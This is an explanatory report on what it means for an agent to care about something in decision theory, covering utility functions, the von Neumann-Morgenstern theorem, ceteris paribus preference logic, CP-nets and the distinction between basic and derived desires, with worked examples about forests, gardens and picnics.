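# What it is for an agent to care about something: preference, utility functions, and subjective and objective value

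## States, preferences and utility functions

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs and desires bear on what it should choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses "agent" to mean an entity, usually a person, that can deliberate and act. In decision theory, an agent cares about something when it prefers states of the world with more of it to states with less, all else equal. Someone who cares about forests, for example, prefers states with more forest. The value of a state for an agent is the state's place in the agent's utility function.

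This definition does not include feelings, and many philosophers think caring requires more than preferring. The definition's advantage is that economists, mathematicians and philosophers have given its main terms exact meanings, most of them in the first half of the twentieth century.

### States, outcomes and lotteries

A state of the world is a way things could be, specified in every respect that matters to the question. For the neighbour, a state might include how much of the ridge behind her house is wooded, whether the local sawmill is open and how much tax she pays. An outcome is a state that may result from a choice. A proposition is a claim about the world, such as "the ridge is wooded", and decision theorists treat it as the set of states in which it is true.

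People usually say that they want things, such as tea or a bigger flat. In his lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz argues that what they want underneath is for certain states to obtain. Someone who wants tea wants to drink it, and merely owning a cup of tea that is locked in a safe would not satisfy her desire.

The words "in every respect that matters" are important because describing outcomes too coarsely can make preferences look contradictory. Schwarz borrows an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A man picks the medium slice of cake when the plate holds a small, a medium and a large one, but picks the small slice when the plate holds only the small and the medium. If an outcome is just a size of slice, he prefers medium to small and also small to medium. If the outcome also includes whether he took the biggest slice on the plate, the contradiction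 disappears, because he likes cake but dislikes looking greedy. However, any behaviour comes out consistent if outcomes are described finely enough, which becomes a serious worry when the question is whether a system has preferences at all.

Most choices have uncertain results, which the theory represents as lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, for instance a 70 per cent chance that the ridge stays wooded and a 30 per cent chance that it ends up bare.

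### Preference as a ranking

A preference is an agent's ranking of one state, proposition or lottery above another. Economics books often define it through choice. John Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, uses a definition on which a person prefers A to B if she would choose A when she could have either, but he adds that it needs repair. A preference ranking has to allow ties, yet a person who is indifferent between A and B will still take one, and the definition then implies that she prefers it.

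Decision theorists usually require the ranking to be complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if the agent prefers A to C whenever it prefers A to B and B to C.

David Poole and Alan Mackworth defend both conditions in their textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents*. Their argument for transitivity is the "money pump". Suppose a landowner prefers an oak wood to a beech wood, a beech wood to a pine wood, and a pine wood to an oak wood. Starting with pine, she will pay a little to swap it for beech, a little more to swap the beech for oak, and more again to get from oak back to pine. She then has the same wood she started with and less money, and nothing stops her from repeating the cycle. For completeness, Poole and Mackworth argue that an agent has to act, and in acting it ranks one option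 over the other, at least implicitly. This argument is weaker, because someone who must pick one of two careers will pick one but may still have no view about which is better, or about whether they are equally good.

If an agent's ranking of finitely many states is complete and transitive, it can be represented by a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to the states the agent prefers. So far this is ordinal utility, meaning that only the order of the numbers matters. In Schwarz's example, a person chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 describe her preferences correctly, and so do 100, 0 and −8. Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" held that choices support nothing stronger than ordinal utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, John Hicks and Roy Allen went further in the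 1930s and argued that economists should drop any richer notion of utility, to free their subject from the psychology of pleasure.

Ordinal numbers are not enough when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the tea drinker can choose between coffee for certain and a coin toss that gives her tea on heads and milk on tails. If tea, coffee and milk are scored 3, 2 and 1, the toss averages 2, the same as coffee. If they are scored 100, 0 and −8, it averages 46, far more than coffee. Both scales fit her ranking of the drinks, so the ranking alone cannot settle which option she should take or show how much more she wants tea than coffee.

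### How a lottery fixes the middle number

An agent has preferences among lotteries as well as among outcomes, and those further preferences determine the numbers its utility function assigns to outcomes. Frank Ramsey showed this in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version in 1944.

Suppose the neighbour prefers a fully wooded ridge to a half-wooded one, and a half-wooded ridge to a bare one. We can give the bare ridge utility 0 and the fully wooded ridge utility 1. These two choices are arbitrary, like calling the freezing point of water 0 and its boiling point 100. She can have either the half-wooded ridge for certain or a lottery between the other two outcomes. She takes the lottery when the chance of a fully wooded ridge is 90 per cent, refuses it at 50 per cent, and is indifferent at 70 per cent. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of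 its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities, so the 70 per cent lottery has expected utility 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. If she ranks lotteries by expected utility, the half-wooded ridge must also have utility 0.7.

The method also works for outcomes better or worse than both anchors. Suppose she would like it even better if the forest spread into the next valley, and is indifferent between a fully wooded ridge for certain and an even chance of the spreading forest or the bare ridge. Half of the spreading forest's utility then equals 1, so its utility is 2.

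The table has the three original outcomes on three scales, with one further lottery for comparison.

| Option | First scale | Times 10, plus 20 | First scale, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare ridge | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Half-wooded ridge | 0.7 | 27 | 0.49 |
| Fully wooded ridge | 1 | 30 | 1 |
| 60% fully wooded, 40% bare | 0.6 | 26 | 0.6 |

She prefers the half-wooded ridge to the lottery, and the first scale represents this by giving the ridge a utility of 0.7 and the lottery an expected utility of 0.6. Multiplying every utility by 10 and adding 20 changes these values to 27 and 26, so the ridge still ranks higher. Multiplying every outcome's utility by a positive number *a* and adding *b* does the same to every lottery's expected utility, so the ranking of options always stays the same. Squaring the utilities keeps the order of the three outcomes but ranks the lottery above the half-wooded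 ridge, so the squared utilities no longer represent her preferences.

Changing the unit and zero point preserves the ratios between differences in utility. In both columns, the step from bare to half-wooded is 7/3 the size of the step from half-wooded to fully wooded. The change does not preserve ratios between utilities, just as 20 degrees is twice 10 degrees in Celsius, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Utility is called cardinal when the ratios between its differences are meaningful.

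### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The method assumes that the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, which the ordinalists doubted. Von Neumann and Morgenstern identified the conditions on preferences under which the method works. These conditions, usually stated as four axioms, apply to preferences over lotteries as well as outcomes.

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
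- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C, and the same goes for indifference.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some lottery between A and C that is close enough to a sure A still beats B, and one that is close enough to a sure C still loses to B.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, it stays so when the agent has, in both cases, the same chance of getting some third thing C instead.

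Schwarz lists a fifth axiom, Reduction, under which the agent is indifferent between two lotteries that lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities, even if one of them gives tickets for another lottery as prizes. Authors who list four axioms usually include this in the definition of a lottery.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. They also proved that this function is unique except for its unit and zero point. The proof works the same way as the ridge example. By continuity, every outcome is exactly as good as some lottery between the best and worst outcomes. By independence, those lotteries can replace the outcomes inside any larger lottery. Reduction then turns the result into a single lottery between the best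 and worst outcomes. The agent prefers whichever lottery gives the bigger chance of the best outcome, and that chance is the lottery's expected utility.

Schwarz argues that this does not make expected utility true by definition, since an agent's preferences can violate the axioms, in which case the method finds no utility function. A conservationist violates continuity if they would refuse every gamble with the ridge, however small the chance of losing it, but still prefer a full forest to half of one. Ordinary people violate independence in the Allais paradox (1953). Many prefer a certain million dollars to a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. The two choices differ only in an 89 per cent chance that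 both options share, which yields a million in the first choice and nothing in the second. By independence, this shared part should not affect which option they prefer.

Wording can shift preferences too. Poole and Mackworth report an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that threatens 600 people. When the safe programme was described as saving 200 people, 72 per cent of the subjects chose it over a gamble. When it was described as letting 400 die, 22 per cent did. Because the outcomes were identical, the subjects were ranking descriptions, at least in part. So a real person has a utility function only approximately. Defenders of the axioms mostly offer them as a standard for rational preference, and people's failure to meet a standard does not refute it. But some philosophers think the Allais choices are reasonable and therefore reject independence.

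### Two meanings of "utility"

The word "utility" has a confusing history. Broome (1991), in *Utility*, starts from Jeremy Bentham, who used it to mean an object's tendency to produce benefit or happiness. According to Broome, economists after W. S. Jevons used it instead for the good that the object produces, so a person's utility became her own welfare, or how well her life goes for her. Later they added a technical meaning, the value of a function that represents a person's preferences. The welfare and technical meanings are both still in use, and in *Lessons from economics* Broome complains that writers slide from one to the other without noticing.

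What a person prefers can easily differ from what is good for them. Broome brushes his teeth thoroughly because he thinks it protects them, but his dentist has begun to hint that it wears them out. If the dentist is right, Broome prefers what is worse for him. Better information could correct his preference, but it would not change that of the mother in Schwarz's example, who knowingly takes on hardship for the sake of her children. A psychological hedonist, who holds that people are ultimately moved only by their own pleasure and pain, will say that she must secretly expect to be better off. The hedonist may be right, but this is a claim about human beings that needs evidence and cannot be established by a choice of vocabulary. Schwarz uses "utility" for whatever motivates the agent, including duty, terror, love and motives the agent is unaware of. From here on, this report uses the word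 only in Schwarz's sense.

Even for a selfish person, von Neumann–Morgenstern utility may not measure welfare. Broome imagines someone whose day is as good as the number of hours she spends on philosophy. If her utility were her welfare, she would be indifferent between one hour for certain and an even gamble between two hours and none, but she may reasonably prefer the certain hour. John Harsanyi, an economist who did equate utility with welfare, took the theorem's utilities to express how much importance people attach to their various goals. Kenneth Arrow had already objected in 1951 that one could square the utilities and describe the same person as maximising the expected square root of the new numbers. The expected-utility scale is more convenient for describing choices under risk, but Arrow thought it had no further ethical standing. Broome thinks Arrow was right about what the theorem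 shows, but that Harsanyi could have given a better argument. Similarly, the neighbour's 0.7 might reflect how good she finds half a forest or how much she dislikes gambling with the ridge, and the theorem gives no way to tell which.

### What the theory leaves open

Expected utility theory is also easy to confuse with utilitarianism, mostly because of the name. In *Modern utilitarianism*, Broome breaks classical utilitarianism into four principles: one should do the act with the best consequences; the goodness of a state is its goodness for people; that goodness is the total of individual wellbeing; and wellbeing is pleasure minus pain. These principles all concern morality or welfare, whereas expected utility theory concerns the coherence of a single agent's preferences and is, in Broome's phrase, "not itself a moral theory". Nor does it supply the sums that a utilitarian needs, since each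 person's utilities have their own arbitrary unit and zero point and can't be meaningfully added to another person's without a common scale. Harsanyi based an argument for utilitarianism on expected utility theory, but he needed the further premise that utility measures wellbeing.

The theory also does not determine what an agent should want. Arbital's *Utility function*, an online explainer, gives the example that no axiom assigns chocolate ice cream more utility than vanilla. The utility of chocolate only expresses how strongly the agent seeks chocolate compared with other things. It is not a separate goal that the agent pursues by getting chocolate. David Hume held that it is not contrary to reason for a man to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger. Someone with that preference can satisfy every axiom, and so can a neighbour who wants the ridge bare.

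One may still criticise such desires. Schwarz describes a person whose abusive partner has manipulated her into wanting above all to please him. Her choices may serve her desires perfectly well, but an observer can still hold that she ought to have different ones. A utility function records an agent's preferences between whole states, whether those preferences are good or bad. A state with more forest on the ridge will usually differ in other ways too, perhaps with a closed sawmill or a higher tax bill. The neighbour might rank it lower for those reasons and still care about forests.

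## Preferring more of something, all else equal

To see what the neighbour thinks of forest alone, we have to look at her preferences between states that have different amounts of forest but are the same in everything else that matters to her. This is why the definition of caring includes the words "all else equal", or *ceteris paribus*. Nearly all the disputes about the definition concern those words.

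### The definition

An attribute is a feature that varies between states and may matter to the agent, such as the number of trees. A list of attributes is complete if the agent is indifferent between any two states that match on all of them. If X is an attribute on a complete list, we can write each state as (x, y), where x is the state's level of X and y is its levels of all the other attributes.

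- The agent cares positively about X if, for every y and any two levels x and x′ with x greater than x′, it prefers (x, y) to (x′, y).
- The agent cares negatively about X if, in every such comparison, it prefers the state with less X.
- The agent is indifferent to X if, in every such comparison, it is indifferent between the two states.

These conditions are demanding because they must hold in every comparison, so a local version is useful. An agent cares positively about X within a range if it prefers more X in all comparisons between states in that range, for instance among gardens with no more than two trees. An agent that wants more X in some states and less in others meets none of the three conditions overall, but it still cares about X in the broad sense that the level of X sometimes affects its ranking.

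If a utility function *u* represents the agent's preferences, caring positively about X means that *u*(x, y) rises with x whatever y is. Only the order of the numbers matters here, so squaring the neighbour's utilities would not change whether she cares about forest. The definition does not need lotteries, so the ordinalists could have accepted it.

### A gardener with trees and birds

Suppose a gardener's possible gardens differ only in the number of trees, *t*, from 0 to 4, and the number of birds, *b*. The table gives her utility for each number of trees under three utility functions.

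| Trees | 2*t* + *b*, with 1 bird | *t*(4 − *t*) + *b*, with 1 bird | *t* × *b*, with no birds | *t* × *b*, with 3 birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 12 |

With utility 2*t* + *b*, each extra tree adds 2 and each extra bird adds 1, so she cares positively about both. She still prefers a garden with two trees and five birds (utility 9) to one with three trees and one bird (utility 7). This is consistent with her caring about trees, because the two gardens also differ in birds. Whether she cares about trees is a separate question from her exchange rate, which is how many birds she would accept in place of a tree.

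With utility *t*(4 − *t*) + *b*, the tree term takes the values 0, 3, 4, 3, 0 as *t* goes from 0 to 4. She wants more trees up to two and fewer after that, perhaps because a third tree would darken the kitchen. So she cares positively about trees from 0 to 2 and negatively from 2 to 4. If her satiation were milder, she would be indifferent to extra trees once she had two.

The gardener's tree term equals 4 − (*t* − 2)², so it depends only on how far the number of trees is from two. If we replace the number of trees on the list with that distance, the list is still complete, since she is indifferent between one tree and three when the birds are the same. She cares negatively about the distance, with no need for a restricted range. So whether an agent always wants more or less of something depends partly on how we describe the attribute. If we allow any description, the definition becomes trivial,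 because every agent with a utility function cares positively about the attribute "how highly I rank this state". A claim that someone cares about X is informative only if we can tell how much X a state contains without first consulting their preferences.

If her utility is *t* × *b*, more trees make no difference to her in a garden without birds, but are better once there is at least one bird. She therefore fails the strict test for caring positively about trees, but passes it among gardens that have birds. She also passes a weaker test, on which more trees are never worse and sometimes better. The same is true of birds, which matter to her only if there are trees. Because her ranking of tree numbers depends on the number of birds, her preferences are not separable.

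### Von Wright's four cases

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright developed an early logic of such preferences in *The Logic of Preference* (1963). It deals with states of affairs that either hold or do not, such as there being an oak in the garden, rather than with quantities. A garden can have an oak, a pond, both, or neither. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025), von Wright explained preferring an oak to a pond in terms of which changes the agent would prefer from each of these four starting points.

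- If she has both, she would rather lose the pond and keep the oak than lose the oak and keep the pond.
- If she has only the oak, she would rather leave things as they are than exchange it for a pond.
- If she has only the pond, she would rather exchange it for an oak than leave things as they are.
- If she has neither, she would rather get the oak without the pond than the pond without the oak.

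In each case she is comparing an oak without a pond to a pond without an oak. Von Wright therefore took "she prefers *p* to *q*" to mean that she prefers *p*-and-not-*q* to *q*-and-not-*p*. Ordinary speech mostly works this way too. In the doctoral thesis *Rational Causes*, Till Grüne considers someone who says they would rather have an apartment in New York than a house in Tuscany. Someone could own both, but a listener takes the remark to be about having one without the other, because a comparison that involved owning both would not help anyone choose between them.

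Von Wright's amplification principle expresses "all else equal". Under this principle, an agent prefers *p* to *q* only if, for any other state of affairs *r*, she prefers *p* to *q* when *r* holds in both cases and when it holds in neither. In an example from *Everything Else Being Equal* (van Benthem, Girard and Roy 2009), a person prefers her raincoat to her umbrella whether or not she has her boots. She would still take the umbrella with boots over the raincoat without them. That choice is consistent with the principle, which does not compare cases where only one option includes the boots.

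Holding all else equal greatly reduces the number of comparisons a preference requires. Grüne considers worlds that differ in four independent facts, one of which is *p*, so there are eight worlds with *p* and eight without. If preferring *p* to its absence meant preferring every world with *p* to every world without it, the preference would require 64 comparisons. With all else equal, it requires only eight, one for each way of settling the other three facts.

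### Why these preferences leave gaps

Nine years later, in *The logic of preference reconsidered* (1972), von Wright called preferences of this kind "holistic". He held that they are asymmetric and transitive but do not put states of affairs into a single linear order. He thought much confusion in earlier work came from overlooking this.

For example, suppose the gardener would rather have an oak than a pond if the garden is sunny, but a pond than an oak if it is already dark. She can rank every fully described garden without hesitation. But she prefers neither oaks to ponds nor ponds to oaks all else equal, because such a preference would have to hold whatever the rest of the garden is like, and hers depends on how sunny it is. She isn't indifferent between them either, because she has a definite preference in any particular garden.

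Transitivity is less secure than von Wright's result suggests. Suppose that, all else equal, the gardener prefers an oak to a pond and a pond to a shed. By her first preference, she ranks an oak with a shed above a pond with a shed. By her second, she ranks an oak with a pond above an oak with a shed. She therefore ranks an oak with a pond above a pond with a shed, so she prefers an oak to a shed when there is a pond. When each item stands alone, she prefers the oak to the pond and the pond to the shed, so she also prefers the oak to the shed.

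But the argument relies on comparisons with a garden that has an oak and a shed. If the plot is too small for both, that garden is impossible, and she could rank a pond with a shed above an oak with a pond without contradicting either of her original preferences. Van Benthem and colleagues show that, in their logic, transitivity can fail when the facts held constant change from one comparison to the next. Here the shed is constant in one comparison, the oak in another and the pond in a third. Preferences between whole states can therefore be transitive even when preferences between the things in those states are not.

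### Preferring something to its absence

Some definitions of "good" use ceteris paribus preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* traces one to Brogan (1919): a thing is good if it is better than its negation and bad if it is worse. Von Wright considered the same idea and concluded that it conflicts with several deep-rooted intuitions about value.

The problem is that the definition counts the absence of anything good as bad, and vice versa. Most people would prefer winning a lottery to not winning it, all else equal. If that makes winning good, it also makes not winning bad, although someone who doesn't win may be no worse off than she was the day before. Similarly, the definition counts the absence of toothache as a positive good, although it seems to be merely the absence of something bad.

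Von Wright thought a better definition needs a state with no value to compare all others with, and he drew on G. E. Moore's idea of an "empty" world. Winning the lottery could then be better than this neutral state, not winning could be equal to it, and having a toothache could be worse. Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa had proposed a different neutral standard in 1966. They counted a state of affairs as indifferent if it is neither better nor worse than its negation, and as good if it is better than some indifferent state.

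The definition of caring does not include a neutral point between good and bad. A gardener who cares positively about trees prefers four trees to three and three to two, but this does not imply that she considers three trees good or two trees bad. Her utility function does not determine this either, because its zero point is arbitrary.

### How much has to be equal

Von Wright's 1972 logic compares possible worlds, which specify every detail. A gardener choosing between an oak and a pond doesn't consider every detail of the world, so Sven Ove Hansson's *What is ceteris paribus preference?* (1996) starts from "contextually complete" alternatives. There must be at least two of them, each must be consistent, and if one settles whether a claim is true, all the others must settle it too. The gardener's alternatives might specify the trees, the birds and the light in the kitchen, and leave out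 everything else. Such an alternative is close to a state, in the sense of something specified in every respect that matters to the question.

Hansson then builds preferences between states of affairs out of preferences between alternatives. A rule he calls a representation function selects the pairs of alternatives relevant to comparing *p* with *q*. The agent considers *p* at least as good as *q* if, in every selected pair, it considers the *p*-alternative at least as good as the *q*-alternative. Hansson suggests that the rule can select pairs by similarity. "All else equal" can then mean that the two alternatives are as alike as the difference between *p* and *q* allows, which is useful when an exact match is impossible.

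The phrase "all else equal" is also ambiguous. Someone says he prefers red wine to white, then orders white with his fish. Van Benthem and colleagues distinguish two things he might have meant. On the "normality" reading, he prefers red under normal conditions, and fish is an exception that does not refute him. On the "equality" reading, he must prefer red whenever the two options are otherwise the same. He prefers white when both wines come with fish, so on this reading his statement is false.

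Van Benthem and colleagues make the equality reading precise with an idea that Jon Doyle and Michael Wellman published in 1994. They divide the possible states into classes whose members agree on all the facts held constant, and they ignore comparisons between members of different classes. In the wine example, dinners with fish form one class and dinners without fish form another. On the equality reading, a ceteris paribus preference has to hold inside every class, while on the normality reading it has to hold only inside the normal ones.

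The definition of caring uses the equality reading, which is very strict when applied globally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who generally prefers red wine but would not drink it if it were poisoned. For almost anything a person wants, one can imagine circumstances in which she would want less of it, so hardly anyone cares positively about anything over all conceivable states. Most everyday claims about what people care about are better read as local, with a range that covers the usual circumstances, but someone then has to specify that range. Van Benthem and colleagues make the same point about normality. Their logic does not supply the normal conditions, which may be infinite in number or partly unknown, so the person building the model has to choose them.

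Game theory has both local and global versions of the equality reading. A strategy is a player's best response if no other strategy would serve her better, given what the other players are actually doing. It is strictly dominant if it serves her better than any other strategy whatever the others do. Van Benthem and colleagues define both in their logic by holding the other players' strategies constant. A gardener's preference for more trees is local, like a best response, if it holds given her present three birds, and global, like a dominant strategy, if it holds however many birds there are.

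### Conditional preference networks

If a preference reverses under some condition, one can include the condition in the preference instead of treating it as an exception. Computer scientists do this with conditional preference networks, or CP-nets. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) presents them as a graphical way to represent preference statements, interpreted as holding all else equal, and to work out which outcomes are preferred to others.

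A CP-net has a node for each variable. An arrow from one variable to another means that the agent's preference about the second depends on the value of the first. Each node has a table that ranks the values of its variable for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) uses the common example of a diner who, all else equal, wants red wine if there is meat and white wine if there is fish. Suppose the diner also prefers meat to fish whatever the wine, and cake to fruit whatever the main course and wine. The network then has three nodes (main course, wine and dessert) and one arrow, from main course to wine.

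Each line of a table ranks pairs of dinners that differ in a single variable, and one can chain these comparisons together. With the same dessert throughout:

1. Meat with red beats meat with white, because the diner wants red with meat.
2. Meat with white beats fish with white, because the diner prefers meat when the wine is the same.
3. Fish with white beats fish with red, because the diner wants white with fish.

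So the network ranks meat with red wine above fish with red wine, and it orders all four combinations of main course and wine. To find the best dinner overall, one starts with the variable that depends on nothing else and follows the arrows. This gives meat, then red wine given meat, with cake for dessert.

Other pairs remain unranked, such as meat, red wine and fruit versus meat, white wine and cake. One dinner has the better wine and the other has the better dessert, and no series of single improvements leads from either to the other. The diner may well prefer one of them, but the tables don't determine which, because they don't show how much the wine matters compared with the dessert.

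A CP-net has the advantage of being compact. Four lines describe the diner's preferences over eight possible dinners. With ten two-valued variables there are 1,024 outcomes, but if each variable depends on at most one other, the tables have at most twenty lines. Under the definition, the diner doesn't care positively or negatively about having red wine, because whether they prefer it depends on the main course. They do care positively about it among dinners with meat.

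### Things that cannot vary alone

The definition requires pairs of states that differ in only one attribute, but some attributes seem unable to vary on their own, sometimes for logical reasons. A gardener cannot gain an oak without gaining a tree. If her list of attributes includes both the number of oaks and the number of trees, adding an oak while keeping the number of trees the same means removing another tree, such as a birch. That comparison makes sense, but it tests whether she prefers oaks to other trees, not whether she wants more oaks.

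The simplest solution is to list oaks and other trees as separate entries. Grüne observes that theorists can choose how to divide states into aspects, and that aspects which imply one another are useless for this purpose. Hansson has a solution for comparisons that cannot avoid the overlap. Suppose someone prefers having an oak to having a tree. On von Wright's reading, she compares having an oak but no tree, which is impossible, to having a tree but no oak. Hansson's rule is to use *p*-and-not-*q* unless *p* implies *q*, in which case *p* is used alone. She then compares having an oak to having a tree but no oak, which is presumably what she meant.

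Causal connections are harder to deal with. When Alexander the Great offered Diogenes of Sinope any favour he liked, Diogenes asked him to stand out of his light. Grüne imagines Diogenes explaining that he would in a sense like to be rich, but could only become rich by accepting a patron. He would then lose his independence and with it his credibility, and people would envy him. A ceteris paribus comparison sets a rich, independent, credible and unenvied Diogenes against a poor one who is the same in all other respects. Grüne objects that Diogenes would not take the rich version seriously, because he could not become rich without those other things changing too.

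Grüne therefore adds two restrictions. The comparison should include only worlds that the agent's causal beliefs allow, and those worlds should match the actual background conditions as closely as possible. On this account, Diogenes prefers poverty to wealth. The second restriction also rules out some odd counterexamples. A person who likes Marmite would not want to eat it if she were allergic, but she isn't, so Grüne thinks that case should not count against her liking it. Likewise, a man who would rather have cholera than cancer is thinking of a world with today's treatments for both.

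These restrictions suit Grüne's purpose, which is to explain and predict what people do. Saying that Diogenes prefers poverty correctly predicts that he will turn down wealthy patrons. But as an account of what he cares about, it loses a distinction Diogenes drew. He objects only to what comes with wealth, just as the neighbour may vote against a forest only because it would close the sawmill. Grüne describes a state that would separate wealth from what comes with it, in which Diogenes secretly inherits a fortune from a distant relative, but leaves it out because Diogenes has no such relative. The definition of caring, however, can include states that are out of reach, as long as the agent can rank them.

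A drawback of this reply is that the agent's behaviour gives no direct evidence of how it ranks the two states if it never faces a choice between them. An observer then has to ask it hypothetical questions or infer the ranking from its other choices. An agent may also have no ranking of states it considers impossible. In that case, the definition doesn't determine whether the agent prefers more of the attribute, and we can only make a claim about the whole package.

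### Whether the definition is circular

"All else equal" has to mean that everything else relevant is equal, because no two gardens differ only in their number of trees. A garden with one more tree also has more leaves, more shade and slightly less carbon dioxide in the air above it. What is relevant to an agent seems to be what the agent cares about. On that reading, a gardener cares about trees if she prefers more trees when everything else she cares about is the same. This definition is circular, because it uses "cares about" to explain what caring is.

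One can avoid the circle by defining when a whole list is complete before examining any item on it. A list is complete if the agent is indifferent between any two states that match on all of it. This condition mentions only indifference, which is part of the agent's preference ranking, so one can apply it without already knowing what she cares about. At least one complete list always exists, since one can include every respect in which the states differ. One can then test the items one at a time and remove any that the list doesn't need. Suppose the gardener's list has trees, birds and garden gnomes. If she is indifferent between any two gardens that match on trees and birds, however many gnomes they have, then the list of trees and birds is already complete, and one can cross the gnomes off. Once no further item can be removed, each remaining item makes a difference to her ranking in at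 least some comparisons.

The procedure does not always give a single answer, though. Suppose that in every garden we consider, the amount of shade is exactly proportional to the number of trees. With trees, shade and birds all on the list, no two gardens differ only in trees, so trees seem not to matter. Shade seems not to matter for the same reason. We can cross off either one but not both, and the result depends on which we cross off first. We can fix this by considering more states, including some where shade is not proportional to the number of trees, such as a garden with bare trees or one with an awning. If the gardener wants the awning as much as the trees, she cared about the shade rather than the trees. This is another reason to keep states that would never occur in practice.

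Adding states does not help when two lists contain the same information in different forms. Take the gardener with utility 2*t* + *b*, and let *n* be the total number of trees and birds together. Since *t* = *n* − *b*, her utility is also 2*n* − *b*. The list of trees and birds and the list of total and birds are both complete, because each determines the other. She cares positively about birds on the first list but negatively on the second, because if the total stays the same, another bird means one fewer tree, and she values a tree more than a bird.

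Both descriptions correctly describe the same preferences. Whether she "cares about birds" depends on what stays the same when the number of birds changes. The circularity objection was therefore wrong about the definition, but there is reason to be suspicious of "all else", since an agent's preferences alone do not determine a unique list. Most people would say that the gardener likes birds and would find the list with the total contrived. Justifying that judgement requires an account of which things she wants for their own sake.

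## Caring about something for its own sake

Someone who wants to hang a picture would rather have a hammer than not, but she doesn't care about hammers. So preferring to have X is not enough for caring about X. The all-else-equal test gives the right answer here, because if the picture hangs equally well either way, she is indifferent to whether she has a hammer. But the test doesn't explain where her preference for the hammer comes from. It also can't always settle which of several descriptions names the thing an agent wants for its own sake, as the gardener's two lists showed.

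### Basic and derived desires

Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, calls a desire derived if another desire, combined with the agent's beliefs, motivates it, and basic otherwise. A thirsty person's desire for water is normally basic. Her desire to turn on the tap derives from that desire and her belief that doing so is a good way to get water.

One way to find a person's basic desires is to keep asking why they want what they want. Hume, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, imagines a man who exercises to stay healthy, and wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful, but cannot say why he hates pain. Hume concluded that such a chain of reasons cannot go on forever, so people must want some things for their own sake. He did not discuss circular chains, such as wanting health in order to work and wanting to work in order to stay healthy. But someone who had only those two desires, each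 held solely for the sake of the other, would have no reason to start with either.

The distinction is also commonly described as one between "terminal" and "instrumental" values. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the example of a man who wants to give his sister penicillin because he expects it to cure her pneumonia. Her life is a terminal value for him, and the penicillin is an instrumental one. Yudkowsky rejects his own first definition, that a terminal value is something the agent wants whatever its consequences. The man would not save his sister if saving her caused a black hole to swallow the Earth, but her life is still a terminal value because he isn't saving her in order to keep black holes away.

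Yudkowsky's solution is to assign utilities to whole outcomes. "She recovers and the Earth survives" is a different outcome from "she recovers and the Earth is destroyed", and her life is a terminal value if it contributes to the utility of the whole outcome. Penicillin need not appear in the utility function. In the simplest version, her survival has utility 1 and her death 0, and she has a 90 per cent chance of surviving with penicillin and a 30 per cent chance without it. Giving the drug has an expected utility of 0.9, against 0.3 for withholding it. If the man came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, the probabilities and expected utilities would change, but the utility of her survival would still be 1.

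Many philosophers say that a person "intrinsically values" what she wants for its own sake, though Christine Korsgaard warns against confusing this with the value a thing has in itself.

### Jeffrey's axiom

To show how derived desires depend on beliefs, we need utilities for propositions such as "I have a hammer", which leave many things open. Richard Jeffrey found the general rule in the 1960s. If A and B cannot both be true, and the agent does not rule out both, then

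U(A or B) = U(A) × Cr(A | A or B) + U(B) × Cr(B | A or B)

Here U is utility, and Cr(A | A or B) is the agent's credence in A given that A or B is true. In words, the utility of "A or B" is the average of the utilities of A and B, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each is, given that one of them is true.

Schwarz illustrates the axiom in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* with a picnic that will take place in Alder Park, Buckeye Park or Cedar Park. Suppose a guest gives Alder utility 10 and Buckeye utility 4, and her credences in the three parks are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. If she learned that the picnic would not be in Cedar Park, her credence in Alder would rise to 0.75 and in Buckeye to 0.25. So "Alder or Buckeye" has utility 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5. Her original credences would be the wrong weights, because they would give 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 3.4, which is less than the utility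 of Buckeye alone, even though the only other possibility is the park she likes best.

The same rule applies to the hammer. "I have a hammer" covers states in which the picture goes up and states in which it doesn't. If these have utilities 10 and 0, and she is 90 per cent confident that the picture will go up if she has a hammer, then having a hammer has utility 9. If she discovers that the wall is concrete and her confidence drops to 10 per cent, the utility of having a hammer drops to 1, although she wants the picture on the wall as much as before.

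On the standard interpretation, which Leonard Savage suggested to Jeffrey, the utility of a proposition measures how much the agent would welcome the news that it is true (Bradley and Stefánsson 2015, *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*). How welcome the news is depends on what else the agent would expect to be true on learning it, and therefore on the agent's beliefs.

As Schwarz points out, this makes "derived" slightly broader than "instrumental". The guest's desire for a picnic in Alder or Buckeye derives from her attitudes to each park, but having a picnic in one or the other is not a means to having one in Alder.

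### Concerns and the intrinsic utility function

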